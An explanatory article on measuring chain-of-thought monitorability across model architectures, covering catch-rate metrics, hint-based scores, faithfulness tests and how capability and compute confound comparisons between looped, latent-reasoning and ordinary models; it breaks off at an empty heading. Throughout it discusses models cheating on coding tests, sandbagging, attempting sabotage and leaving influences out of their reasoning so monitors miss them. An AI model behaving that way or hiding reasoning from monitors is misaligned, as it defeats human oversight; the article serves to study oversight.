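# Controlling for capability and compute when comparing monitorability across model architectures

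## Why a higher catch rate may not mean a more monitorable architecture

Chain-of-thought monitoring oversees AI language models by reading the reasoning they write before they answer or act, called the chain of thought (CoT). A monitor is whatever inspects the model for a specified behaviour, such as cheating on a test. It may be a person, a second language model or a small classifier, and besides the CoT it may look at the model's actions or its activations, the numbers the model computes internally. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which an automated monitor reads the CoT and flags suspicious responses. The developer can then block them, replace them with safer actions or review them more closely. The method has some success because models that exploit a flawed test or obey a planted instruction often write down that they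 are doing so.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a specified behaviour from the material available to it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines it in a way that depends on both the monitor and the model under observation. A better monitor raises the score of an unchanged model, so comparisons between models have to use the same monitor.

Researchers now want to compare how monitorable different architectures are because some newer designs do part of their reasoning in hidden numerical states. But two models with different architectures usually also differ in capability, size and the computation they spend on an answer, and each of these can change how often a monitor catches a behaviour.

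### Catch rates and false alarms

The catch rate is the share of true cases of the behaviour that the monitor flags. Papers also call it recall, true positive rate or detection rate. If a model cheats in 100 runs and the monitor flags 78 of them, the catch rate is 78%.

The catch rate alone is easy to inflate, since a monitor that flags every run has a catch rate of 100% and is useless. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore report both the miss rate, the share of true cases the monitor fails to flag, and the false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. They tested 22 language models as monitors and found that, for most of them, fewer misses came with more false alarms. How much false alarms matter depends on the use. Yang and colleagues worry about false alarms overwhelming reviewers, while Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with many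 false alarms can be useful where it is easy to have the model try again.

Some studies combine both errors into one score. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a score from earlier work that is zero for a monitor that always flags or never flags. Another common choice is AUROC, the probability that the monitor scores a random true case higher than a random false one, where 0.5 is chance.

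The choice of metric can determine whether there is a gap to explain. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compares prompts that nudge a model implicitly with prompts that explicitly tell it to act on the nudge. In three of the settings, the catch rate was 46, 11 and 42 points higher with the explicit instruction. A combined score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose by only 0.33, 0.01 and 0.34, so the advantage nearly disappeared in the second setting. This happened because models that declined to follow the instruction still discussed it in their CoT, and the monitor counted the discussion as influence. Two architectures could differ in the same way, since a model that comments on everything in its prompt will give its monitor a high catch rate and many false alarms.

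### Three kinds of model

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which updates the model's numerical state. Each pass through the stack produces one token, a word or a piece of a word, which is added to the text that the next pass takes as input. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result computed by the last layer can reach the first layer only as a written token, so any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to go through the text at some point.

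*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes this argument quantitative by defining opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without an interpretable intermediate step. For a model that writes out its reasoning, this is the depth of a single forward pass. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the paper calculates upper bounds of 4,490 elementary operations for the model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. So ordinary models already differ in how much serial computation they can do between two tokens, even without a change of architecture.

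A second kind of model replaces the written reasoning with a fixed number of continuous states, fewer than the tokens they stand in for. At these steps the model samples no token and instead feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input. It then returns to ordinary text to give its answer. This is the simplest form of latent reasoning, in which a model carries its intermediate reasoning in numerical states instead of text. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, relate it to the looped designs described below, but the two differ a good deal for a monitor, because with continuous states the only text left to read is the answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, consider two substitutes for reading the reasoning, which are translating the hidden states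 back into words and training a classifier (a probe) directly on the activations. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, calculate opaque depth here as the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of latent steps, so it grows quickly.

Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, apply the same stack of layers several times for each token. They still produce text and can still write a CoT. The extra work happens between one token and the next. If the stack has L layers and the model runs through it T times (T is the loop depth), then the effective depth, the number of layers a token passes through counting every repetition, is

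effective depth = L × T.

Ouro-2.6B-Thinking is one of the looped models that Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained and released with *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. It stores weights for 48 layers and by default runs through them 4 times, which gives it 48 × 4 = 192 effective layers. For designs that loop only the middle layers, Wang and colleagues note that the effective count is the number of looped layers multiplied by the number of loops, T, plus the number of layers that run once.

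Looping and depth are separate properties. Looping reuses weights, which lets a model be very deep with fewer parameters, but a looped model need not be very deep. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of a developer who replaces a 120-layer model with 60 layers looped twice, which leaves the depth about the same. A study that compares a looped model with an ordinary one may therefore be varying the reuse of weights, the depth, or both.

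### How capability and compute get into the comparison

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a CoT may show what a model is doing. On some tasks, the model cannot succeed without writing out its reasoning. On others, it could, but has a propensity to write its reasoning anyway. They regard the second reason as a weaker ground for oversight, since the model doesn't have to write down the relevant steps. Even when a task requires some written reasoning, the incriminating part may still be missing. As a model's no-CoT ability (what it can solve when it must answer without writing any reasoning) grows, fewer tasks require written reasoning. This is as true of an ordinary transformer that its developer has made larger or trained better as it is of a looped one.

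Skill can also raise a model's catch rate, because a weak model may write reasoning too muddled for any monitor to follow. OpenAI raises the possibility that smaller models use the CoT less effectively. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed for the answer). It grades only correct answers to hard questions, so that a model's lack of capability doesn't distort its scores. Five reasoning models all scored between 95% and 100% on both measures. The filter is sensible, but the stronger of two models will still solve more questions, some of them harder, so their scores are based on different sets of questions.

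Capability also affects the behaviour being monitored. A monitor can catch only what occurs, and a stronger model may complete a sabotage that a weaker one would fail at, so its catch rate may cover a different kind of case. Many experiments put a hint in the prompt, such as a user's guess at the answer, and test whether the monitor can tell from the CoT that the model relied on it. The hint effect is how much more often the model gives the hinted answer when the hint is present, and it varies widely across models. When Ferreira and colleagues added the correct answer as a hint to maths problems, a model that writes no reasoning went from 25.5% to 47.5% correct, while one of their latent-reasoning models fell from 55.5% to 30.7%. They judged that such differences could confound a comparison between reasoning modes, and trained the models further before comparing them. Wang and colleagues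 score only runs in which the model reached the target outcome with the hint present, and only questions where the hint helped. How such scores respond to a model's unaided accuracy depends on their formulas.

Inference compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to produce an answer, can increase in two ways that seem to have opposite effects on monitoring. A larger model, or one that loops more, uses more compute per token, which OpenAI argues gives more room for thinking in the activations. A model that writes for longer uses more compute by producing more tokens, and OpenAI found that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. So a model that uses more compute could be harder or easier to oversee, depending on where the compute went.

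OpenAI also trained a family of models spanning two orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, ran each at many levels of reasoning effort, and compared their monitorability at equal pass rates on standard tests. In general, replacing a large model at low effort with a smaller model at higher effort improved monitorability, but used more inference compute and slightly reduced capability. This is decent evidence that model size affects monitorability even at matched capability. The evidence is limited because OpenAI trained each model only once and its medium-sized model was well off the trend.

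Matching parameter counts does not control for capability or compute. Zhu and colleagues report that their looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. If that result carries over, a looped model is likely to be more capable than an ordinary model of the same size. It also uses several times as much compute per token. In controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that looping left the amount of stored knowledge unchanged, at about 2 bits per parameter, but greatly improved the models' ability to combine facts over several steps, which is much of what other models use a CoT for.

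### Two invented models

An invented example shows how large a gap the first of these routes can produce on its own. In it, two models both show some forbidden behaviour on every task in a test, and the monitor flags every run whose text reveals the behaviour and no others. Both models reveal it in 90% of the tasks they can do only by writing out their reasoning, and in 30% of the tasks they can do without writing it out. The models differ only in how many of the tasks require written reasoning, which is 80% for the weaker model and 40% for the stronger one.

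| Invented model | Needs writing (90% revealed) | Does not (30% revealed) | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 80% of tasks | 20% of tasks | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% |
| Stronger | 40% of tasks | 60% of tasks | 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30% = 54% |

The two models' catch rates differ by 24 points, even though the models behave alike within each kind of task. The gap arises because one model needs to write out its reasoning on more of the tasks. The share of tasks that require writing differs by 40 points between the models, and needing to write changes the catch rate by 60 points, which gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

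Giving both models the same questions would not remove the gap in catch rates, because they already get the same questions in the example. Suppose the weaker model needs to write out its reasoning on every task where the stronger one does. Then both need to on 40% of the tasks and neither needs to on 20%, and their catch rates are identical on all of these tasks. The whole gap comes from the remaining 40%, where only the weaker model needs to write out its reasoning.

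A less monitorable model can even have a higher catch rate. Suppose a third invented model reveals the behaviour in 80% of the tasks where it needs to write out its reasoning and 20% of those where it doesn't, both lower than the stronger model's rates. If it is so weak that it needs to write out its reasoning on 90% of the test, its catch rate is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%, twenty points above the stronger model's.

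At a 54% catch rate, whoever deploys the stronger model on those tasks will still miss 46% of the cases, whatever the reason. But the figures cannot show that its architecture is the cause, because the arithmetic does not depend on the architecture of any of the three models.

Any comparison of monitorability across architectures needs to separate the part of a gap caused by the architecture from the part that would appear between any two models with the same difference in capability and compute. This became a practical problem in September 2026, when OpenAI reported much lower CoT monitorability for GPT-6 Astra than for its earlier models. Outside researchers could not tell whether the drop came from greater capability or from a looped design, which they only suspected the model had.

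The obvious remedy is a matched comparison, in which researchers choose or adjust the models to be equal on a stated quantity such as accuracy or parameter count. The difficulty is choosing the quantity. If looping raises no-CoT ability, and higher no-CoT ability lowers the catch rate, then matching the models on no-CoT ability removes part of the effect under study. If researchers don't match on it, they attribute to the architecture a drop in the catch rate that more training of an ordinary model might also have produced.

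## The first warning: a faithfulness score that tracked accuracy

In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues encountered a version of this problem while comparing ordinary transformers of different sizes. Their paper, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a CoT is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents the process behind the model's answer. They could not observe that process directly, so they altered or removed the CoT and checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the reasoning might be post-hoc, written to fit a conclusion the model would have reached anyway. They saw no strong reason to believe that such reasoning would be faithful.

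### The 2023 experiments

Most of the experiments used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, Lanham and colleagues cut the CoT off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. In another, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue. The CoT changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

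In a further test, replacing the CoT with strings of dots, which gave the model extra tokens to process but no reasoning to read, did not raise accuracy. For this model, extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of writing out its reasoning.

To compare model sizes, they used a measure that needed less compute and ranked the tasks in much the same order as the longer tests. Each model answered every question once with a CoT and once without, and they counted how often the two answers matched. They treated a high share of matches as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. The models came from a single series and ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters.

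The 13-billion-parameter model looked the most faithful. Its answers with and without a CoT matched least often on six of the eight tasks, and less often than the 175-billion model's on seven. Models below 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from a CoT, and Lanham and colleagues suspected that they were not yet capable of using one. Above 13 billion, matches became more common again on most tasks. On a separate set of addition problems, matches also became more common as model size increased, and at any given size they were more common for easier sums. Lanham and colleagues concluded that models produce faithful reasoning on a task only within a certain range of capability, and that people who need faithful explanations may have to choose a less capable model.

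### Why a capable model looks unfaithful

The rise at the top of the curve needs no change in how honestly the models write. Suppose a model answers a share a of the questions correctly without a CoT and a share b with one. Even if its mistakes overlap as little as possible, it must be right both times on at least

a + b − 1

of the questions. Each question has one correct option, so being right both times means giving the same answer both times. On ARC Easy, one of the science sets, the 175-billion model scored 96% with and without its CoT. At least 92% of its answers therefore had to match, and the CoT could not have changed more than 8% of them. On AQuA it scored 28% without a CoT and 43% with one. Those figures add up to less than 100%, so they impose no minimum.

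The score would be the same whether the text on ARC Easy described the model's reasoning accurately or was made up. A model asked for 5! may write out 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120 even if it can produce 120 without writing anything, and the text could still describe a calculation it performs. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, and that they had no independent way of seeing how the model reached its answers.

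### The replication

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, tested whether the curve would appear in other models. They ran the same eight benchmarks on three model families with public weights: Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion), and FLAN-T5 together with the related FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion).

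The Pythia models produced a similar V-shaped curve, but its low point was at 1 billion parameters. Among the Llama models, the share of matches rose from the smallest size upwards. The FLAN-T5 models showed no clear trend by themselves. Their published results also need some caution, because three of the models have identical figures on ARC Easy to two decimal places.

Bentham and colleagues suspected that some small models were choosing the same letter every time. To check, they gave the options in one order with the CoT and in a different order without it. These are some of their results on ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, most with four options.

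| Model | Accuracy with CoT | Answers match, same order | Answers match, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia DPO 70M | 24.0% | 99.6% | 23.0% |
| Pythia DPO 410M | 22.9% | 89.3% | 24.6% |
| Pythia DPO 1B | 28.0% | 35.6% | 22.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 58.4% | 66.6% | 52.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.0% | 70.9% | 62.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 76.6% | 76.4% | 75.2% |

The smallest Pythia model was guessing, with 24% accuracy, but it gave the same answer with and without a CoT on 99.6% of the questions. This makes it the least faithful model in the table on the original measure. With the options in different orders, its rate of matching answers fell to 23%, about what chance would give. The largest Llama model's rate hardly changed, because it was choosing an answer by its content.

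The low point of the Pythia curve is misleading too. A model that guesses afresh each time will give the same answer twice on only about a quarter of four-option questions, so it will look very faithful. The 1-billion-parameter model comes close to this. But guessing is unlikely to explain the low point in the 2023 study, because on four of its eight tasks, the model size with the fewest matches also gained the most accuracy from a CoT.

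Position bias, the preference for certain letters, can therefore produce the left-hand side of the curve. Bentham and colleagues could not determine whether it did so in the original study because they had no access to those models.

### The normalised score

Bentham and colleagues then corrected the score itself. They divided the share of matches by a measure of how strongly each model sticks to a letter:

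normalised unfaithfulness = U / N

Here U is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a CoT. N is the share on which it picks the same letter before and after the researchers shuffle the options, answering without a CoT both times. A model that always chooses A has U = 1 and N = 1, so its score is 1 regardless of how many of its answers are correct.

After this correction, the left-hand side of the Pythia curve became much flatter, while the Llama models still looked less faithful as they grew. Across models and benchmarks, accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the raw score (R² = 0.025, where R² is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for). With the corrected score, R² rose to 0.74, and more accurate models scored as less faithful. Bentham and colleagues cautioned against using changes of answer to assess faithfulness. They thought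 it too simple to conclude from this result that capable models reason differently from their text wherever they solve a task well.

The formula itself may account for some of the correlation. A model that always answers correctly has U = 1, but with four options the right answer keeps its letter after only about a quarter of the shuffles. So N is about 0.25 and the normalised score is about 4, four times that of the model that always chooses A. Dividing by N corrects for position bias but also raises the scores of capable models. This can't explain all of the correlation, because the version with different option orders doesn't divide by anything and its correlation with accuracy was even stronger, at R² = 0.862.

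### A broken score or a real link?

The score may correlate with accuracy because it partly measures accuracy, or because skill changes how much a model relies on its text. In the second case, a good measure of reliance should vary with accuracy. To distinguish these explanations, researchers can alter the text only for questions the model answers correctly. If the correlation arises only because right answers coincide, the effect of the alteration should not depend on how hard the question is for that model.

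Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly with a CoT, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They used the same format and the same kinds of error across 29 subjects in the exam benchmark MMLU. The share of cases in which Gemma-2-9B went on to a wrong answer ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts, and was higher in subjects that were harder for the model. Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate than Gemma on all three benchmarks in the study, and the errors led it to a wrong answer more often on each.

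This is good evidence of a real link, at least in models of this size, but the link is not universal. A DeepSeek reasoning model was misled in only 2.7% of the MMLU cases despite an accuracy of 52.4%. Jia and Mu attribute this partly to the model's tendency to check its own work and partly to the way they selected its answers. They also note that their measure of difficulty, the model's own accuracy, depends on both how hard a question is and how competent the model is.

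Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, found a link in the opposite direction. Models tracked four lettered boxes through a series of swaps, writing down the full arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one written arrangement with a wrong but valid one and counted how often the model continued correctly from it. Across 25 models of up to 14 billion parameters, this rate correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on the tracking task (r = 0.99).

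A correlation that high should raise suspicion, since a model must be able to track swaps to continue correctly from any arrangement. Xin therefore looked only at problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the edit. Among the 12 more capable models, the rate still rose with size (a rank correlation of 0.80). But a weak model can get the steps before the edit right and still go wrong on the swaps after it. In the full results, the models Xin checked for returning to the true arrangement did so in at most 6% of runs, and small models that failed to follow the edit mostly made some other mistake or gave no usable answer. Much of the trend may therefore still reflect skill, and the experiment does not show that small models were ignoring their text.

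The two studies are compatible if a model's reliance on its CoT depends on whether it could do the task without one. Without a CoT, none of Xin's capable models did better than chance on problems with four or more swaps, so they had to use it, and the better models used it more accurately. On easy exam questions, a model can reach the answer without the CoT, so it can ignore an error there. More capable models may therefore rely on the CoT more on some tasks and less on others.

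So the R² of 0.74 probably reflects both a flaw in the score and a real effect. Either way, the score fails as a way to compare architectures. If a looped model can answer more questions correctly without a CoT, its answers with and without one will tend to match more often. It will then look less faithful than an ordinary model even if the two write identical CoTs.

### Later measures, and what they leave open

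Later studies mostly use other tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists several in current use. Some still edit the CoT and check whether the answer changes as expected. Others check whether the CoT acknowledges a hint that changed the answer, or compare the CoT with the model's internal features. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* measures faithfulness by how well a predictor, given a model's answer and CoT on one question, predicts the model's answer to a similar question.

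Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test counts CoTs as unfaithful when they are only incomplete. In some models, more than half of the CoTs that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. One of those measures, described in the paper's 2025 version, comes from the 2023 study. It replaces the whole CoT with three dots and counts the CoT as faithful if the answer changes.

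None of these measures monitorability directly. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness as a relation between the text and the computation that produced the answer. It defines monitorability as dependent on the monitor, which has to do better than a simple baseline on new cases. In one of the paper's studies, a panel of language models judged whether another model's security analyses were correct. Although the panel had the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, it was right on only 42% of the cases for the main model, when labelling every analysis correct would have scored 53%.

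*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that, conversely, a CoT may give a monitor useful evidence without faithfully explaining how the model reached its answer. A model may also write down reasoning it doesn't need to reach its answer. Deleting that reasoning would not change what the model does, but a monitor that reads it can still catch the behaviour.

A model can also depend on its CoT while leaving out what the monitor is looking for. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) give the example of a diagnostic model that may need to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, but then take the patient's age into account in a single pass, without mentioning it. In their experiments on a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that the model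 had almost no chance of giving without a CoT, and this influence almost never appeared in the CoT. Removing the CoT would have changed nearly all of these answers, so the 2023 measure would have rated the reasoning as faithful, while a monitor checking for the influence of sex would have found almost nothing.

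## How benchmark scores depend on a model's unaided accuracy

Newer benchmarks leave the CoT intact and test whether a monitor can find something specific in it. A model's accuracy also affects these scores, though less obviously. To score the monitor in tests that use hints, researchers need to know how many of the answers matching the hint were given because of it. That number depends on how often the model gives the same answer unaided, meaning without the hint but still with a CoT.

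Two suites deal with this using the same formula. The first is OpenAI's, which produced the results on model size described earlier. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes it in full. The second is MonitorBench (2026). The study of looped models by Wang and colleagues, which has the same first author as MonitorBench, Han Wang, explains how MonitorBench calculates its score.

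### OpenAI's three types of evaluation

OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations, and they fall into three types.

Intervention evaluations run each question many times with and without a change to the prompt. The change may be a claim that a Stanford professor favours option D or, more realistically, a patient's own guess at the diagnosis. A monitor reads the model's output and decides whether the change influenced the answer.

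Process evaluations use problems that can be solved in only a few ways. One problem is to find the speed of a muon that travels 1,000 metres during its average lifetime, and human experts listed three ways to solve it. If the model's answer is correct, the monitor looks for one of those methods in the text.

Outcome-property evaluations cover behaviour that researchers can establish from the output alone. In one, the model gets a coding task whose tests no honest program should be able to pass. If the tests pass, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should report it.

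All three types of evaluation depend on what the model manages to do. Process evaluations count only correct answers, so models of different skill are again scored on different problems. In the sabotage tests, OpenAI's monitors often flagged models that attempted the forbidden task and failed, and those flags were scored as false alarms. A model that fails at sabotage could therefore look less monitorable than one that succeeds. Guan and colleagues removed some of these cases as a short-term fix.

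High skill can also cause scoring errors. If a coding limit is meant to be impossible to meet but is only very tight, a skilled enough model may meet it without cheating. The benchmark then counts a monitor that correctly reports no cheating as having missed a case. Outside researchers have criticised the coding tasks for this reason. Guan and colleagues found that, in all but one of the outcome-property environments, the only misses they could identify seemed to come from wrong labels.

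### The g-mean² metric

OpenAI reports its results as g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

g-mean² = catch rate × true negative rate

The true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags at random half the time scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Guan and colleagues chose g-mean² because models differ in how often they show the behaviour, and many common scores change with that frequency even if the monitor is equally good on every model. F1, for example, combines the catch rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of cheating runs and clears 99% of honest ones. Its F1 is 0.99 if half of the runs involve cheating, but 0.66 if only 1% do. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases.

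The formula changes with the type of evaluation. In process evaluations, a model may use the right theorem and still answer incorrectly, so there are no clear negatives. OpenAI therefore sets the true negative rate to 1, which makes the score equal to the catch rate. The problem is harder in intervention evaluations, because researchers usually cannot tell which individual answers the hint caused.

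### From a flag rate to a score

Let p₁ be the rate at which the model gives the hinted answer when the hint is present, and p₀ the rate when it is absent. The hint effect is TE = p₁ − p₀. The smallest share of the hinted answers that the hint must have caused is

R = TE / p₁.

The score compares this with F, the monitor's flag rate among runs that had the hint and gave the hinted answer:

score = F / R, capped at 1.

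The division is justified because it accounts for successes that don't depend on the hint. If half of a model's successes with the hint would have happened without it, an ideal monitor will flag only the other half, so a flag rate of 50% should receive the maximum score.

Wang and colleagues describe MonitorBench's score as this capped ratio alone. OpenAI uses the ratio as the catch rate in g-mean². It calculates the true negative rate as the geometric mean of two figures, one from runs without the hint and one from runs where the hint was present but the model answered differently. Unlike the capped ratio alone, g-mean² therefore penalises false alarms.

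The table below compares two invented models that have the same success rate with the hint and the same flag rate. The last column gives the range of true catch rates that would fit these figures. The true catch rate is the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor flagged.

| Invented model | Success unaided | Success with hint | Flag rate | R | Score | Possible true catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
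| Stronger | 40% | 80% | 45% | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0% to 90% |
| Weaker | 10% | 80% | 45% | 0.875 | 0.51 | 37% to 51% |

The monitor flags the same share of successes for both models, yet their scores differ by 39 points, entirely because the models differ in accuracy without the hint.

The stronger model's 0.90 may overstate the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor caught, depending on which runs it flagged. Suppose each model succeeds in 200 runs, the monitor flags 90 of each model's successful runs, and the hint caused only the minimum number of successes. For the stronger model, that minimum is 100. If all 90 flags are on those 100 runs, the monitor caught 90% of the answers that the hint caused. But the model may also have mentioned the hint in the other 100 runs, where it would have succeeded anyway. If all 90 flags are on those runs, the monitor caught none of the answers that the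 hint caused. For the weaker model, the minimum is 175, so at most 25 flags can be on runs that would have succeeded without the hint. The monitor therefore caught between 65 (37%) and 90 (51%) of the 175.

*Learning to Be Monitored* proves the general result. The true catch rate lies between

(F + R − 1) / R, or 0 if that is negative, and F / R, or 1 if that is greater.

The benchmark score is the upper limit. In the example, the weaker model's range lies inside the stronger model's, so these figures cannot show which is more monitorable. According to *Learning to Be Monitored*, Guan and two colleagues at OpenAI published equivalent limits in a research note on 20 October 2026.

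The two limits can be much closer together in practice. *Learning to Be Monitored* tested three open models on 12 MonitorBench tasks. Before any extra training, the models' average scores were only 4 to 9 points lower with the lower limit than with the upper one. The choice of limit can matter more on single tasks. After one kind of training, Qwen3.5-4B's score on a set of logic questions rose by 12 points using the upper limit but fell by 6 using the lower.

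There is also some evidence that the flags are mostly correct. Guan and colleagues wrote cases in which a model mentions the hint and gives the hinted answer, but not because of the hint, and their monitor rarely flagged these. This result covers only one monitor on hand-written cases, so it doesn't show how a different monitor would handle a model that habitually comments on its prompt.

R can also be too low, which inflates the score. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses among four options without the hint, so it picks the hinted one 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint in 80% of runs and guesses in the rest, which gives 85% hinted answers. R is then 0.60 / 0.85, or about 71%, although the model followed the hint in 80 of every 85 hinted answers, or 94%. A monitor therefore needs to flag only about 71% of the hinted answers to get the maximum score.

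So far, higher accuracy has raised the score because the hint in the example gives the right answer. MonitorBench's answer-hint tasks and OpenAI's test with the patient's guess also use hints of this kind. But OpenAI's sandbagging test, which gives the model a reason to hide what it knows, supplies a wrong answer. An accurate model seldom gives that answer unaided, so p₀ is low and R is close to 1. Suppose one model gets 40% of four-option questions right and another gets 90%, and each spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. Unaided, the weaker model picks a given wrong option 20% of the time and the stronger one 3.3%. With the same 80% and 45% as before, the weaker model scores 0.60 and the stronger one 0.47. A suite that mixes both kinds of hint can therefore favour the stronger model on one task and penalise it on another.

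Guan and colleagues recommend tasks on which the model rarely gives the hinted answer unaided, such as open-ended questions. If p₀ is zero, R is 1 and the score equals the flag rate, so this source of distortion disappears.

### Different questions for different models

If the hint doesn't make the hinted answer more common, R is zero or negative and the formula no longer makes sense. Both suites therefore drop questions with a hint effect of zero or less. But the effect depends on the model as well as the question. A model that always solves a problem cannot do better when the prompt contains the correct answer, so the suites drop the problem from that model's test but keep it in a weaker model's.

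Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and the hint always gives the right answer. Unaided, the weaker model can't solve any of them, and the stronger one solves all the easy ones. With the hint, both always answer correctly. When they need the hint, both models reveal it in 80% of runs on easy questions and 40% on hard ones. The weaker model needs it on all 100 questions, so its score is 60%. The stronger model's score is 40%, because only the 50 hard questions count for it. On those hard questions, the two models' scores are identical. If both models revealed the hint more often on hard questions than on easy ones, the stronger model would score higher.

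Outside critics of the released evaluations have raised the same objection, that the filter can leave few questions, and different ones for each model. As a precaution, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI drop an evaluation for every model in a figure if any of those models shows too little of the target behaviour in it. Within the remaining evaluations, the set of usable questions still varies by model.

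A stricter solution is to score only the questions on which the hint works for every model compared. *Learning to Be Monitored* did this for each model before and after training, and Wang and colleagues did it when they varied the loop depth of a model. This removes the gap in the example above, but each additional model can only shrink the set of questions. When the hints are correct, the remaining questions are ones that even the strongest model finds hard. R still differs between models on those questions.

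### Noise from few runs

Researchers also have to estimate the hint effect from a limited number of runs, or rollouts. Wang and colleagues used four per test instance. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time and the hint makes no difference. With four runs in each condition, the hinted runs will still produce more correct answers 36% of the time, and the question will pass the filter.

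More runs make the false effects smaller, but they don't stop the filter from keeping them. With 30 runs in each condition, the same question passes 45% of the time, because exact ties become rarer.

Questions that pass the filter by chance can badly distort the average. If the hint had no influence on a question, a good monitor should flag nothing, and the formula then gives the question a score of 0. Suppose the hint influences a model's answers on 20 questions, which score 0.90 each, and has no effect on another 80. If 29 of those 80 pass the filter by chance and score 0, the average over the 49 questions is 0.37, even though the CoT for those 29 had no influence to disclose.

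R is also unstable when there are few runs, even if the effect is real. Suppose a model succeeds in three of four runs with the hint and two of four without it, and the monitor flags one of the three successes with the hint. The flag rate and R are both one third, so the score is 1. If one more unaided run had failed, R would have been two thirds and the score 0.5.

OpenAI ran into this problem when the score on its sandbagging test seemed to collapse during the reinforcement learning of its o3 model. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the drop to noise rather than to the model learning to conceal deliberate failures, which was the obvious worry. As training went on, the hint effect had shrunk towards zero, and the metric was increasingly scoring ordinary mistakes as sandbagging. When the researchers read samples from the later stages, they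 found that many of the wrong answers differed from the one the prompt had supplied.

Their new filter splits the 30 runs in each condition into a group of 18 and a group of 12. A question qualifies if the hint effect in the group of 18 is more than 1.96 times its standard error. They then calculate the score from the other 12 runs, provided the effect is positive there too. Questions that pass a strict filter tend to be ones where luck exaggerated the effect, so calculating the score from the same runs would make R too large and the score too low. From about step 600 of training, fewer than 10% of the sandbagging questions qualified, which is too few to report a score under OpenAI's rules.

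Other developers have begun to use this procedure. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, using 30 responses per condition, two-stage filtering and one fixed monitor. The two models scored about the same on the process tasks and on a science test with encoded hints.

The new filter addresses the noise but makes the choice of questions depend even more on unaided accuracy. With the usual formula for the standard error, a question with a correct hint can never qualify for a model that answers it correctly in 15 or more of the 18 unaided runs, because even a perfect score with the hint would be too small an improvement. The old filter would have kept many of these questions for the stronger model, along with a lot of noise.

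The remaining noise can change the order of models. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) ranked 12 models on several of these tests and warns that the rankings are sensitive to noise, particularly on the GPQA science questions and on WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. Nearly all the models scored close to the maximum on two other tests and close to the minimum on one about moral judgements, so these three tests do little to distinguish them.

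### What the suites find about size and capability

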